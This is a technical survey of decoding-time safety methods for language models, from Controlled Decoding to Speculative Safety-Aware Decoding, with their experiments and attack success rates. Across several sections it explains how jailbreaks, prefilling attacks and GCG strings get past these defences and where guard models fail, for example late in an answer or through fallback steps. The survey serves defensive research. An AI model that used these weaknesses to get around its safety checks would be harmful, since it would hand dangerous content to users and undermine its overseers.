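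The objection has merit, because Controlled Decoding computes values as if steering stopped after the next token. But for safety, the average seems to be the better guide. An opening from which the target model writes something terrible half the time is worth the risk only if later steering almost never fails.

### Single tokens or whole blocks

A program can also use *blockwise* control, in which the target model samples several continuations, for example six of 32 tokens each. The prefix scorer rates them, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats from there. The logits don't change, but the effect on the text is similar to changing them, because the program rarely keeps tokens that lead to low values.

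*Best-of-n sampling*, a common and simple way to improve answers, does the same with complete answers. The target model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. The user has to wait until all n are finished, whereas blockwise control can display text after the first block. Blockwise control also needs fewer samples for the same effect. Picking the best of n candidates shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.93 for 50 complete answers. When each block is picked from six candidates, the bound is 0.96 per block, or 2.88 for an answer of three blocks.

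Selection can choose only among texts that the target model wrote, which is a weakness for safety. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one of six blocks begins with it is 0.6%. Token-by-token control at λ = 5 could raise the probability of "Sorry" to 13%, as calculated above. Neither figure is reassuring against a jailbreak that makes refusals very rare, but increasing λ can make token-by-token control stronger.

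### What the experiments measured

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google language model, as the target and as the starting point for the prefix scorer, so in most of their experiments the scorer was as large as the model it steered. They compared Controlled Decoding with best-of-n sampling and with three ways of retraining the target model: PPO, DPO and IPO. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, adjusts the weights to increase reward while limiting the KL divergence. DPO and IPO train on pairs of better and worse answers. For each method, the researchers measured how much reward it gained for a given KL divergence from the original model.

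The first reward was the length of the answer, which can be measured without error. Blockwise CD-Q with six candidates did about as well as best-of-n with 50. Token-by-token control was less effective but still beat all three training methods.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward came from a *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. A larger PaLM 2 model compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. Token-by-token control helped little. Blockwise control helped considerably more and clearly beat PPO and IPO, but it didn't match best-of-n. In summarising Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q also beat IPO but fell short of best-of-n.

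One likely reason is the quality of the scorers. Given pairs of finished answers, the reward model identified the one that people preferred 71% of the time, while both prefix scorers did so 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The prefix scorers are unlikely to be more accurate when they have only the first few words of an answer. Longer blocks, up to the tested maximum of 32 tokens, generally gave more improvement for the same KL divergence.

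The most relevant experiment for small guard models tested whether a scorer works on a model it was not trained for. The researchers used the scorer for PaLM 2-XXS, without retraining, to steer two larger PaLM 2 models, one for length and the other for helpfulness and harmlessness. It performed about as well as best-of-n in both cases. One model's value function therefore seems to approximate that of a larger model in the same family well enough to be usable, at least when the two behave similarly. Using a careful model's scorer to steer an uncensored model would be a much harder test.

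Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness with Controlled Decoding made answers longer, so the researchers subtracted a length score from the value while the model was running. This brought the length back to normal but lowered quality somewhat. PPO would have needed another training run for each new balance between length and quality. Controlled Decoding also worked on a target already trained with DPO, which needed eight candidates per block to reach about the same quality and KL divergence as one without DPO training reached with 32.

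These results are good evidence for steering in general but weak evidence for safety. The test conversations came from Reddit rather than from people with harmful requests. The judge chose the answer that was more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", criteria that don't include harm. The results include no attack success rate. Mudgal and colleagues saw "inconsistent behavior" when using alignment methods to improve safety, and they call for extreme caution in doing so.

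### Borrowing an ordinary reward model

Reward models are widely available, and *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses one in place of a prefix scorer. At each step, the program appends each of the target model's 10 most likely tokens to the prefix in turn, and the reward model scores the results. The program adds w times this score to the target model's own score for the token, then picks the token with the highest total. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the target, this raised the average reward by 20% over always taking the most probable token, though the same reward model did both the steering and the measuring. GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good in 64% of comparisons. As w increased, the reward rose and then fell, and at high w the answers drifted away from the prompt.

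ARGS is still a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it with w = 0.5 on tests of harmful requests and over-refusal, and with w = 1 on general conversations. A deployed model would need one setting for all of these, because its prompts don't come labeled by type.

ARGS uses the reward model to score fragments, although the model was trained only on finished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give fragments any score. Training only requires the better of two finished answers to get the higher score, so it doesn't constrain the scores of fragments. A reward model that gave every fragment a zero and every finished answer the right score would fit the training data perfectly. ARGS would then add zero to every candidate until the last token,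 so it would not steer the target model before that point.

Real reward models are less extreme, because a network that scores finished answers usually gives different scores to different unfinished ones too. But those scores can mislead. "I can't help you steal, but" might score high because it resembles a polite refusal, even though whether the answer is safe depends on what follows "but". A value function accounts for what follows by estimating the average score over the ways the target model would finish the answer.

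Rashid and colleagues also trained a reward model on fragments, treating each fragment of a preferred answer as better than the fragment of the same length from the rejected answer. When GPT-2 Large wrote summaries, their method achieved an average reward of 2.36, about the same as PPO's 2.41. ARGS achieved 1.57, Controlled Decoding 0.32, and the unsteered model −0.11.

Their results for conversations were less encouraging. With Llama 2 7B as the target and a reward model one-twentieth its size, the unsteered model scored −1.42 and the three steering methods scored between −1.08 and −0.88. The differences among the three methods were within the margin of error. Picking the best of ten complete answers scored 0.17. Mudgal and colleagues also found that token-by-token control helped little with helpfulness and harmlessness, and that choosing among complete answers helped most.

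### CARDS: scoring only complete thoughts

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the ordinary reward model but changed when it scores the text. Their method, CARDS, has the target model write until its prediction of the next token becomes uncertain, which tends to happen between units of meaning. The reward model then scores the text so far. If the score reaches a threshold, which rises as the answer grows, the program keeps the new segment. If not, it usually discards the segment and has the target model write another. With the paper's settings, it keeps 24% of segments that fall one point short. Li and colleagues found that the reward model was more accurate on such segments than on pieces of fixed length, and that its scores better predicted the score of the finished answer. CARDS avoids the fragments on which a reward model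 is most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't remove the problem that Rashid and colleagues proved.

CARDS is also much faster than ARGS. For an answer of 128 tokens, ARGS needed 5,120 reward scores with 40 candidates per token, while CARDS needed about 39. The target model had to write more text with CARDS, but 100 answers still took 76 minutes instead of 239.

Unlike the Controlled Decoding paper, this one reports attack success rates, and they are worrying. The requests were plainly harmful and used no jailbreak, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

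| Target model and test set | No steering | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, AdvBench | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| LLaMA 7B, SafeRLHF | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B, AdvBench | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, SafeRLHF | 85% | 90% | 82% |

On ordinary conversations, CARDS raised Mistral's average reward from 5.05 to 12.49, but it still gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. PPO and DPO did no better on these tests, so the weakness isn't specific to steering. The reward model is probably part of the cause. It learned from preferences that mix helpfulness with harmlessness, so it can reward a thorough answer to a harmful request. A safety scorer therefore needs a reward that measures only safety. The other part is the limit on selection described above, since LLaMA 7B complied with every AdvBench request and the program had few refusals to choose from.

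Even with such a reward, Controlled Decoding's exponential rule is sensitive to errors in the estimated values. At λ = 5, an error of 0.2 in the difference between two tokens' values changes the odds between them by a factor of 2.7. The rule also shifts probabilities slightly wherever values differ, even when every likely token leads to a safe answer. Einbinder and colleagues therefore replace the exponential with a hard threshold.

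## Blocking only risky tokens: value-filtered decoding

With a hard threshold, Einbinder and colleagues wanted to leave the target model alone until an answer is in danger. Their guard model estimates the value of each prefix, here the probability of a safe ending. The program removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

new probability = target probability / Z if the value after the token is at least c, otherwise 0

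Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the target model's distribution, log(1/Z), of any distribution that avoids the forbidden tokens.

In the example from the previous section, token A has a probability of 0.7 and a value of 0.2, and token B has a probability of 0.3 and a value of 0.9. With c = 0.5, the filter blocks A, B's probability rises to 1, and the KL divergence is log(1/0.3) = 1.20. With c = 0.1, both tokens pass and their probabilities stay the same. When the shop owner asks about theft, nearly every likely token should pass, so the target model would write its usual answer. A token that starts to explain how to defeat a security tag might fail, and the target model would then choose among the remaining tokens.

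### What a perfect guard model would achieve

Suppose the guard model's value estimates were exact. The value of a prefix is the weighted average of the values one token later, so if the prefix is at or above c, at least one next token must keep it there. Once a first token has passed, the program would never run out of permitted tokens. The last token must also pass, and a finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so any threshold above zero would guarantee a safe answer, as long as some first token passes.

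The threshold would then only determine how early the program intervenes. At c = 0.05, an answer could proceed until almost every continuation was unsafe, and the filter would then force an abrupt change of direction. At c = 0.8, the filter would intervene earlier but would also alter many answers that would have ended safely. Measured safety rates fall short of 100% mainly because real guard models make errors.

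### Drawing tokens until one passes

Scoring every token in the vocabulary at each step would take too long, so the program works with samples:

1. The target model draws a token from its own probabilities, and the guard model estimates the value of the prefix with that token added.
2. If the value is at least c, the program keeps the token.
3. If not, the target model draws 39 more candidates, and the program keeps the first one that passes.
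4. If all 40 fail, the program keeps the candidate with the highest estimated value.

Discarding forbidden tokens and drawing again gives the same probabilities as removing them and rescaling, so a token that passes is chosen exactly as the rule requires. The fallback in the last step can break the rule. If a jailbreak leaves "Sorry" with a probability of 0.001 and every other token is unsafe, "Sorry" should become certain under the rule. But 40 draws include it only 3.9% of the time, and otherwise the program uses the least bad of the unsafe tokens. A strong jailbreak could therefore succeed even against a perfect guard model.

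On ordinary test prompts, the program with 40 candidates used the fallback in fewer than 10% of answers at nearly all settings, and using 10 or 80 candidates instead made no clear difference to safety.

The guard model has three layers, which turn the target model's hidden state (4,096 numbers for Mistral 7B) into one score. It has about 34 million parameters, less than half a percent of the target's. To train it, Einbinder and colleagues had the target model answer 5,000 prompts 16 or 24 times each. Llama 3.1 8B then labeled each finished answer safe or unsafe, and every prefix of an answer got the same label as the whole, as in CD-FUDGE.

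This guard model is good at ranking answers, scoring a safe answer above an unsafe one about 95% of the time. It is worse at estimating probabilities, with an average error of 13 to 20 percentage points. One likely reason is that training counts unsafe answers more than twice as heavily as safe ones, because unsafe answers are rarer. That weighting alone would lower the estimate for an answer with a true 0.9 probability of being safe to about 0.79.

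### The bound on needless interventions

If the values are exact, the share of safe answers that the filter changes is at most

c / (1 − c) × E[(1 − p) / p]

where p is the probability that the unsteered target model answers a given prompt safely, and E is the average over the prompts behind its safe answers. At c = 0.2, the first factor is 0.25. The bound is then 2.8% if p is 0.9 for every prompt, and 25% if p is 0.5.

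The formula can be applied without knowing p for each prompt. Prompts with a high p lead to more safe answers and so count for more in the average, which equals the overall share of unsafe answers divided by the overall share of safe ones. If a target model is safe 84% of the time, the filter changes at most 4.8% of its safe answers at c = 0.2.

The proof uses the odds that the answer will end unsafe, (1 − V) / V, where V is the current value. Dividing these odds by their starting level gives a number S, which starts at 1. Among answers that end safely, S is a *martingale*, meaning its expectation after the next token equals its present level.

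The example with tokens A and B confirms this. Of 100 unsteered answers, 41 end safely, so the odds of an unsafe ending start at 59/41 = 1.44. Token A brings the value to 0.2 and the odds to 4, so S becomes 2.78. Token B brings the value to 0.9 and the odds to 1/9, so S becomes 0.077. Of the 41 safe answers, 14 begin with A and 27 with B, so the average of S over them is (14 × 2.78 + 27 × 0.077) / 41 = 1.

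By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in k chance of ever holding k coins. The value falls below c only if S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), and the bound is 1 divided by that number. With c = 0.25 in the example, S would have to exceed 2.08, so the bound is 48%. The filter would actually block token A, which begins 34% of the safe answers. Ville's inequality holds however long the game lasts, so the bound is no higher for an answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 10.

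### Calibration when the values are estimates

The proof fails once a guard model has to estimate the values, because S is a fair game only if each value is exactly the average of the values that can follow it. Estimates that fluctuate can fall below c in answers that were never at risk, and estimates that are too low throughout will do so even more often.

Einbinder and colleagues therefore set c from data, using conformal risk control. The target model answers 1,000 new prompts without steering. They keep the answers that the judge labels safe and record the lowest value the guard model gave at any point in each one. The filter would have changed an answer exactly when this lowest value is below c. They choose the highest c that keeps the share of changed answers within a limit. With 860 safe answers and a limit of 5%, at most 42 may have a lowest value below c, which is slightly less than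 5% to allow for chance in a finite sample.

The guarantee holds however inaccurate the guard model is, but a poor one provides less safety for the same limit. The measured rate of needless interventions stayed close to the chosen limit throughout the experiments.

The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same mix as the calibration prompts, and it applies only to the average over that mix. With an overall rate of 5%, the system could still change half of the safe answers about theft if it changed almost none about cooking. If a company that sells shop alarms used the system, most of its customers would ask about theft, and the 5% rate would no longer hold. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unsafe answers get through.

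### How much safer the answers became

Einbinder and colleagues used three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three collections of prompts that include many harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers the judge rated safe in their comparison with Controlled Decoding. The last column comes from a test in which they added random errors to the guard model's estimates.

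| Test set | Limit on needless interventions | No steering | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Value filter, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The filter did better on all three sets, but the standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly more than chance. The table also doesn't compare the methods at their best, because Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, where it can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. The filter was far from selective, since its limits allowed it to change between 45% and 85% of the answers that were already safe.

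With stricter limits, much of the benefit disappears:

| Limit on needless interventions | HH-RLHF: answers unchanged | HH-RLHF: safe | BeaverTails: answers unchanged | BeaverTails: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 85% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 69% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 48% | 90% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 31% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 15% | 95% |

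At 5%, the limit that a developer would probably prefer, the answers were no safer than without the filter. The guard model seems able to detect danger, but most of the unsafe answers that the filter changed were still unsafe afterwards. On HH-RLHF, the filter changed 17 of every 100 answers at this limit. These included at most 5% of the 84 safe answers, or about 4, so they must have included at least 13 or so of the 16 unsafe ones.

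A low threshold probably explains this. If c is 0.1, a token with an estimated value of 0.12 passes even though the answer will most likely end badly, and a guard model that makes errors won't catch every later step. If the program had stopped at the first warning and shown a stock refusal, only about 3 answers in 100 would have remained unsafe, but it would also have refused about 4 safe ones. These figures are rough because they come from a few hundred prompts, but they suggest the same guard model would have worked better as an output classifier at this setting.

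Filtering made some answers safer and others less safe. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, unsteered Mistral began to give advice on planning a theft, while the filtered version turned to appraising and collecting jewellery. But when a user asked how to make a crack pipe, the unsteered answer explained that this was illegal and dangerous, while the filtered one went on to give an overview of how people build them. Both filtered answers used the 5% limit.

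In a fairer comparison, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS used the same guard model as the filter, and each method was run at five strengths. For a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest to the unsteered ones. The other methods changed every answer, partly because ARGS and Controlled Decoding pick tokens by a different procedure, which alters the wording even where the guard model scores the candidate tokens equally. The filter's answers were about as helpful as those of the other methods, and no more helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF.

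The filter's helpfulness score on HH-RLHF fell from 50% at the 5% limit to 42% at the 85% limit. This drop is hard to interpret because the judge was told to count any compliance as helpful, even instructions for a crime, and any refusal as unhelpful. Some of the drop is therefore what a safety method should cause. Speed fell from 69 to 45 tokens per second over the same range because stricter filtering rejects more candidates.

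### Noise and the judge

To test how much the guard model's errors matter, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to each estimate, up to twice as large as the estimates' usual variation within an answer. The filter beat Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it was more sensitive to noise on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its score dropped from 93.5% to 87.5%. Controlled Decoding scored 79.5% there both without noise and with the most noise.

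Errors in the values could have little effect on Controlled Decoding at such a weak setting. With λ = 0.2, an error of up to 0.2 can move at most 2% of the probability at each token, compared with 46% at λ = 5. The filter is affected only by errors that move a value across the threshold c. With c = 0.5, an error of 0.1 has no effect on a token with a value of 0.9, but it can let through one with a value of 0.45. The filter is therefore more robust when most tokens are clearly safe or clearly unsafe than when many values lie close to c.

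Random noise is also much milder than an attack. It raises some estimates and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel out over an answer. An attacker who gets the guard model to rate harmful text as harmless raises all the estimates at once.

A further weakness is that Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the training answers and judged the results. If it misses some kind of harm, the guard model doesn't learn to avoid that harm and the results don't show it. Einbinder and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 280 answers and agreed with 91.4% of them, after refining its instructions to improve the match. The remaining disagreement is about as large as the filter's gains on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

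Those instructions also determine which interventions count as needless. They require the judge to label an answer unsafe if it describes criminals' tactics in usable detail, "even if framed as educational/prevention". A good answer to the shop owner includes such detail, so a guard model trained on these labels would steer the target model away from that answer, and the change wouldn't count as needless. Einbinder and colleagues didn't test over-refusal separately, so their results can't show how often this happens.

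### InferenceGuard: a budget for harm

The bound and the calibration both protect safe answers from needless changes. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee about safety itself. Its system, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a safety budget of 10. As the answer grows, a network called a cost model scores the text for harm, and the program subtracts each score from the budget. Ignoring a slight discount for later text, three passages that score 2, 3 and 6 would reduce the budget to 8, then 5, then −1, and the answer would count as unsafe from the third passage on.

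InferenceGuard requires each answer to stay within the cost budget, whereas earlier methods for training safe models often limited the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 90, the average is 9, which is within the budget even though one answer is terrible. InferenceGuard gives any answer that exceeds the budget a very large penalty and chooses among the others by helpfulness, as scored by a reward model.

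The search resembles the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding. The target model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, and the program keeps the best 32 to continue from. If none of the continuations is safe, the program tries again and penalises the tokens that the failed ones had at the same positions, which forces the target model to write something different. A guard model with 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the target's size, helps with the selection. It uses the target model's internal states and the remaining budget to predict whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the finished answer will be. However, the reward model has as many parameters as the target, so the whole system is not small.

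### What "almost surely" covers

"Almost surely" means "with probability 1". The proof gives an infinite penalty to every answer that overspends. If a way of choosing tokens has any positive probability of overspending, its average penalty is infinite. A way of choosing tokens with a finite average penalty therefore overspends with probability zero.

The theorem's guarantee applies only if the target model has some way to answer the prompt that always stays within budget, and the program finds the best such way. InferenceGuard only approximates this ideal search, using a limited number of samples and a guard model that can be wrong. If the last retry also fails, the program continues with an unsafe candidate.

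Ji and colleagues also make technical assumptions, for example that the target model's internal states contain all the information that determines the costs. More worryingly, they assume that costs are never negative, so a spent budget never recovers, but many of the average costs they report are below zero. If the program subtracts such scores unchanged, a harmless passage can restore budget for a harmful one. The guarantee also applies only to the cost model's scores, so a dangerous answer that the cost model gives a low cost counts as "safe" under the theorem.

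### Results and running time

Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca, which has had no safety training, and Beaver, which has had a lot, on PKU-SafeRLHF. Both target models have 7 billion parameters. An answer counted as safe if its total cost stayed within the budget. All the steered methods in the table used the running budget. The times are per answer.

| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: time | Beaver: safe | Beaver: time |
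|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 1.1 s | 75.9% | 1.2 s |
| Best of 200 complete answers | 60.1% | 58 s | 97.8% | 58 s |
| Blockwise search without retries | 58.9% | 39 s | 97.4% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard without the small guard model | 88.1% | 65 s | 99.7% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 71 s | 100% | 39 s |

The guarantee doesn't carry over to the program, since 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget. For Beaver, picking the best of 200 answers already gave a safe answer nearly 98% of the time. The budget helped there, because when Ji and colleagues instead ranked the 200 answers by a weighted sum of helpfulness and cost, only 85.8% of the chosen answers were safe.

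For Alpaca, the largest improvement apparently came from the retries, which raised the safe share from 59% to 88%. The small guard model added only 3 points for Alpaca and 0.3 for Beaver. Most of the improvement comes from the large cost model and the many samples, so these results are weak evidence of what a small guard model can achieve alone.

InferenceGuard raised the average reward score from 6.2 to 6.8 for Alpaca and from 5.8 to 10.3 for Beaver, so by the reward model's measure, its safety gains don't appear to come from empty answers. ARGS, steered by the cost model alone, reached 98.4% safety on Beaver, but its reward fell to almost zero and its answers were barely grammatical. In all these comparisons, however, the cost and reward models that guided the search also measured safety and helpfulness, respectively. Beaver's perfect safety score therefore means that the cost model rated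 as safe every answer it had helped to choose.

The most obvious obstacle is running time. In tests on older V100 graphics processors, an answer that took about a second without steering took 39 to 71 seconds with InferenceGuard. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, but an experiment in *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that search may be a poor use of computing against them. When an attacker had written the first tokens of the answer, about 70% of attacks succeeded against blockwise search guided by a 1-billion-parameter guard model, compared with about 50% when the same amount of computing was used to choose among complete answers.

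## A small safe model that also speeds up the large one: Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Most steering slows the target model down, and InferenceGuard slows it drastically. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD; Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a guard model that both steers the target model and drafts text for it, so the pair generates text faster than the target model alone. SSD grew out of SafeDecoding, which steers only the first two tokens of an answer.

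### SafeDecoding: a safer copy for the first two tokens

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) began by examining how a jailbreak changes a model's token probabilities. When they attacked Vicuna-7B with a string of nonsense characters, "Sure" became by far the most likely first token. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the top candidates, so a defence could work by raising their probabilities.

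To do that, they tune a copy of the target model, the *expert*, to refuse. The target model writes two replies to each of 36 harmful requests, and GPT-4 picks out the clear refusals. Tuning the copy on these takes less than a minute. The refusals have to come from the target model because a copy tuned on other text would favour different opening words, and mixing the two models could produce broken sentences.

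The program then mixes the two models by the rule that Shen and colleagues later used in their gate, adding α × (expert probability − target probability) to each token's target probability. Suppose a jailbreak has raised the probability of a complying first token to 0.8 in the target model, while the expert gives it 0.05. At α = 0.3, the new probability is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, so the model will still probably comply. At α = 0.8, it falls to 0.2, and at α = 1 it equals the expert's 0.05. SafeDecoding's default of α = 3 gives the token a score of −1.45, which rules it out.

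The program considers only tokens that both models rank highly. It goes down the two rankings until they share at least five tokens. After two tokens it stops steering, and the target model writes the rest by itself. Xu and colleagues argue that steering for longer would slow the model down and make it too cautious.

Steering two tokens was enough to stop many attacks. On Vicuna, the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak fell from 40–100% to 0–9%, counted by matching refusal phrases, and harm ratings from GPT-4 also fell. Each token took 3 to 7% longer on average. The expert would have been a poor replacement for Vicuna, since it scored 3.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.6 for SafeDecoding and 6.7 for plain Vicuna. SafeDecoding helped much less on Dolphin, an uncensored model, where 24 to 100% of jailbreaks still succeeded.

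The rest of the answer has no protection. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 answers the model first refused and then complied. The method also needs an expert as large as the target model, and many developers want to avoid tuning a model of that size.

### How drafting can pay for steering

A small guard model takes less compute to tune than a large one, and it can also save time through speculative decoding, which SecDecoding used to recover its lost speed. A large model normally needs one pass through its network for each token, because each token depends on the ones before it. If a small model has already drafted three tokens, the large model can compute its probabilities at all three positions in a single pass. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails a check, replaces that one, and has the small model draft again from there.

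*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard check. The program keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, target probability / draft probability). If it rejects the token, it draws a new one from the tokens to which the target model gives a higher probability than the small model does, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose the small model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while a jailbroken target model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A drafted "Sure" always passes. A drafted "Sorry" passes with a probability of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and otherwise the program writes "Sure". "Sorry" therefore opens 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 20% of answers, the same share as if the target model had written alone.

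Ordinary drafting thus passes on neither the small model's caution nor its faults. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this with a 1-billion-parameter draft model trained to prefer harmful replies. On its own, this model refused 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal version. When it drafted for a 3-billion-parameter target model under greedy decoding, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the normal draft model.

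A guard model that drafts tokens can therefore steer only if the program checks its drafts against something other than the target model's probabilities. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Speculative Ensemble* that the program can check them against a mixture of both models' probabilities, and that the text then follows the mixture exactly. They also showed that the share of drafts that pass is at least the small model's weight in the mixture. If that weight is 0.3, the mixture gives every token at least 0.3 times its draft probability, so at least 30% of drafts pass.

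The time saved depends on the share of drafted tokens that pass. Suppose the small model needs a tenth of the target model's time per token and drafts three tokens per round, so a round takes 1.3 times as long as one pass of the target model. If each draft passes with probability a, a round produces 1 + a + a² tokens on average. With a = 0.8, that is 2.44 tokens, or 1.9 times the speed of the target model alone. With a = 0.3, it is 1.39 tokens, a gain of only 7%. Below about a = 0.24, drafting is slower than using the target model alone.

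*Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) had already used one small draft model both to speed up a large model and to steer it, but to improve the quality of the text rather than its safety. It shifts the large model's probabilities by contrasting them with those of the draft model. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025), developers tune the draft model on human preferences, and a modified check lets those preferences influence the output. The paper warns that a draft model aligned for one task may do badly on others.

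### The match ratio

Wang, Zhu and Cheng use TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, as their guard model. The main targets are Vicuna-7B and the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tune TinyLlama on answers that begin to comply and then turn into refusals, so that it can still refuse after an answer has gone wrong.

"Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding" first tried replacing SafeDecoding's expert with TinyLlama, but no value of α worked. A low α left the target model open to attack, and a high one badly damaged its math performance, because TinyLlama can solve very few school math problems. SSD therefore adjusts the steering as the model generates its answer.

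TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and the program records which tokens of the final text agree with the draft. The *match ratio* is the share that agree in each group of seven tokens. For a school mathematics problem, both models tend to write similar sentences, so the ratio is high. If the answer to the would-be thief begins "Sure, here is how", the target model continues with the tips while TinyLlama keeps drafting a refusal, so the ratio is low. A low ratio signals danger because the guard model's safety tuning makes it choose different tokens from the target model.

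The two models can also disagree because TinyLlama is less capable. Gan and colleagues took frequent disagreement as a sign of a badly matched pair, and the match ratio can't distinguish a bad match from danger. Wang, Zhu and Cheng found a clear gap in the ratio between mathematics problems and harmful requests, especially near the start of the answer, but the shop owner's question about theft would be harder to tell apart from a harmful request than a mathematics problem is.

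When the ratio is high, the program steers mildly. It takes the *intersection* of the two models' top tokens, as SafeDecoding does, with α = 0.3 for the Llama 2 models. If none of the target model's first few choices is in the intersection, the program uses the target model's top tokens instead. Without this fallback, it could lose the right digit in a calculation just because the digit wasn't among TinyLlama's top tokens.

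When the ratio is low, the program takes the *union* of each model's ten most likely tokens and raises α to 0.8. "Sorry" can then still be chosen even if the target model ranks it fiftieth. In the earlier example, the complying token has a probability of 0.575 under the mild scheme and 0.2 under the strict one.

Every answer starts under the mild scheme. After seven tokens, the program switches to the strict one if the ratio is below 0.6, meaning that at most four of the seven match. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this comparison, apparently by mistake.) By then a jailbroken target model may have written "Sure, here is how to". A guard model that had learned to refuse only from the first word would probably continue this opening, so its drafts would match and the program would not switch. SSD therefore needs a guard model that can start refusing mid-answer, both to trigger the switch and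 to steer the answer towards a refusal afterwards.

The threshold drops by 0.1 for each further group of seven tokens in which the scheme stays the same, because the two models agree more as the text grows. It reaches zero after 42 tokens under the mild scheme, and the program then has almost no way to switch. Like SecDecoding, SSD therefore offers little protection late in an answer.

Steering also affects the match ratio that triggers the switch to the strict scheme. A draft counts as a match if it agrees with the mixture, not with the target model, so giving the guard model more weight produces more matches. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng raised the mild scheme's α from 0.4 to 0.6 on Llama 2 7B, attack success on answers with a harmful opening unexpectedly rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. They suspect that the stronger steering kept the ratio high and so prevented the switch.

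### Answers that begin with a harmful opening

The main test is a prefilling attack. Wang, Zhu and Cheng took 330 harmful requests and started each answer with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful reply, which the model had to continue. Another language model, Qwen-max, judged the results. Following Qi and colleagues, they also fine-tuned the target models directly on answers that turn from compliance to refusal, and the last column of the table shows the results for these models.

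| Target model | No steering | SafeDecoding | SSD | Fine-tuned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.2% | 64.5% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | not tested | 2.5% | 0.9% |

*Attack success rate with a harmful opening of 10 tokens*

SafeDecoding made almost no difference, as Shen and colleagues also found on Vicuna. Its expert has learned only to refuse from the first word, and in these attacks the first words are already written. SSD stopped most of the attacks, and success rates stayed between 5% and 15% even when the opening was 40 tokens long. On Llama 2 7B, SSD did as well as fine-tuning at that length, with a success rate of 9.7% compared with 10.0% for fine-tuning.

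On Vicuna, SSD did better than fine-tuning the target model, but the comparison is uneven. Wang, Zhu and Cheng strengthened SSD's steering for Vicuna, to α = 0.45 and α = 2, because they had found the model harder to defend. They fine-tuned it with the original recipe's default settings.

The paper reports two different results for the default setting on Llama 2 7B with a 20-token opening. The main results list an attack success rate of 5.76% and an average harm score of 1.56, while the comparison of α values lists 4.50% and 1.28. The second pair looks like a copying error because it is identical to the fine-tuned model's result. A rate of 4.50% is also impossible with 330 requests, whereas 19 harmful answers would give 5.76%. The conclusion is the same with either pair.

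Against jailbreaks that change only the prompt, SSD was the weaker defence on Vicuna:

| Attack on Vicuna | No steering | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request until it works) | 80% | 4% | 18% |
| GCG (optimised nonsense characters) | 86% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 58% | 0% | 8% |

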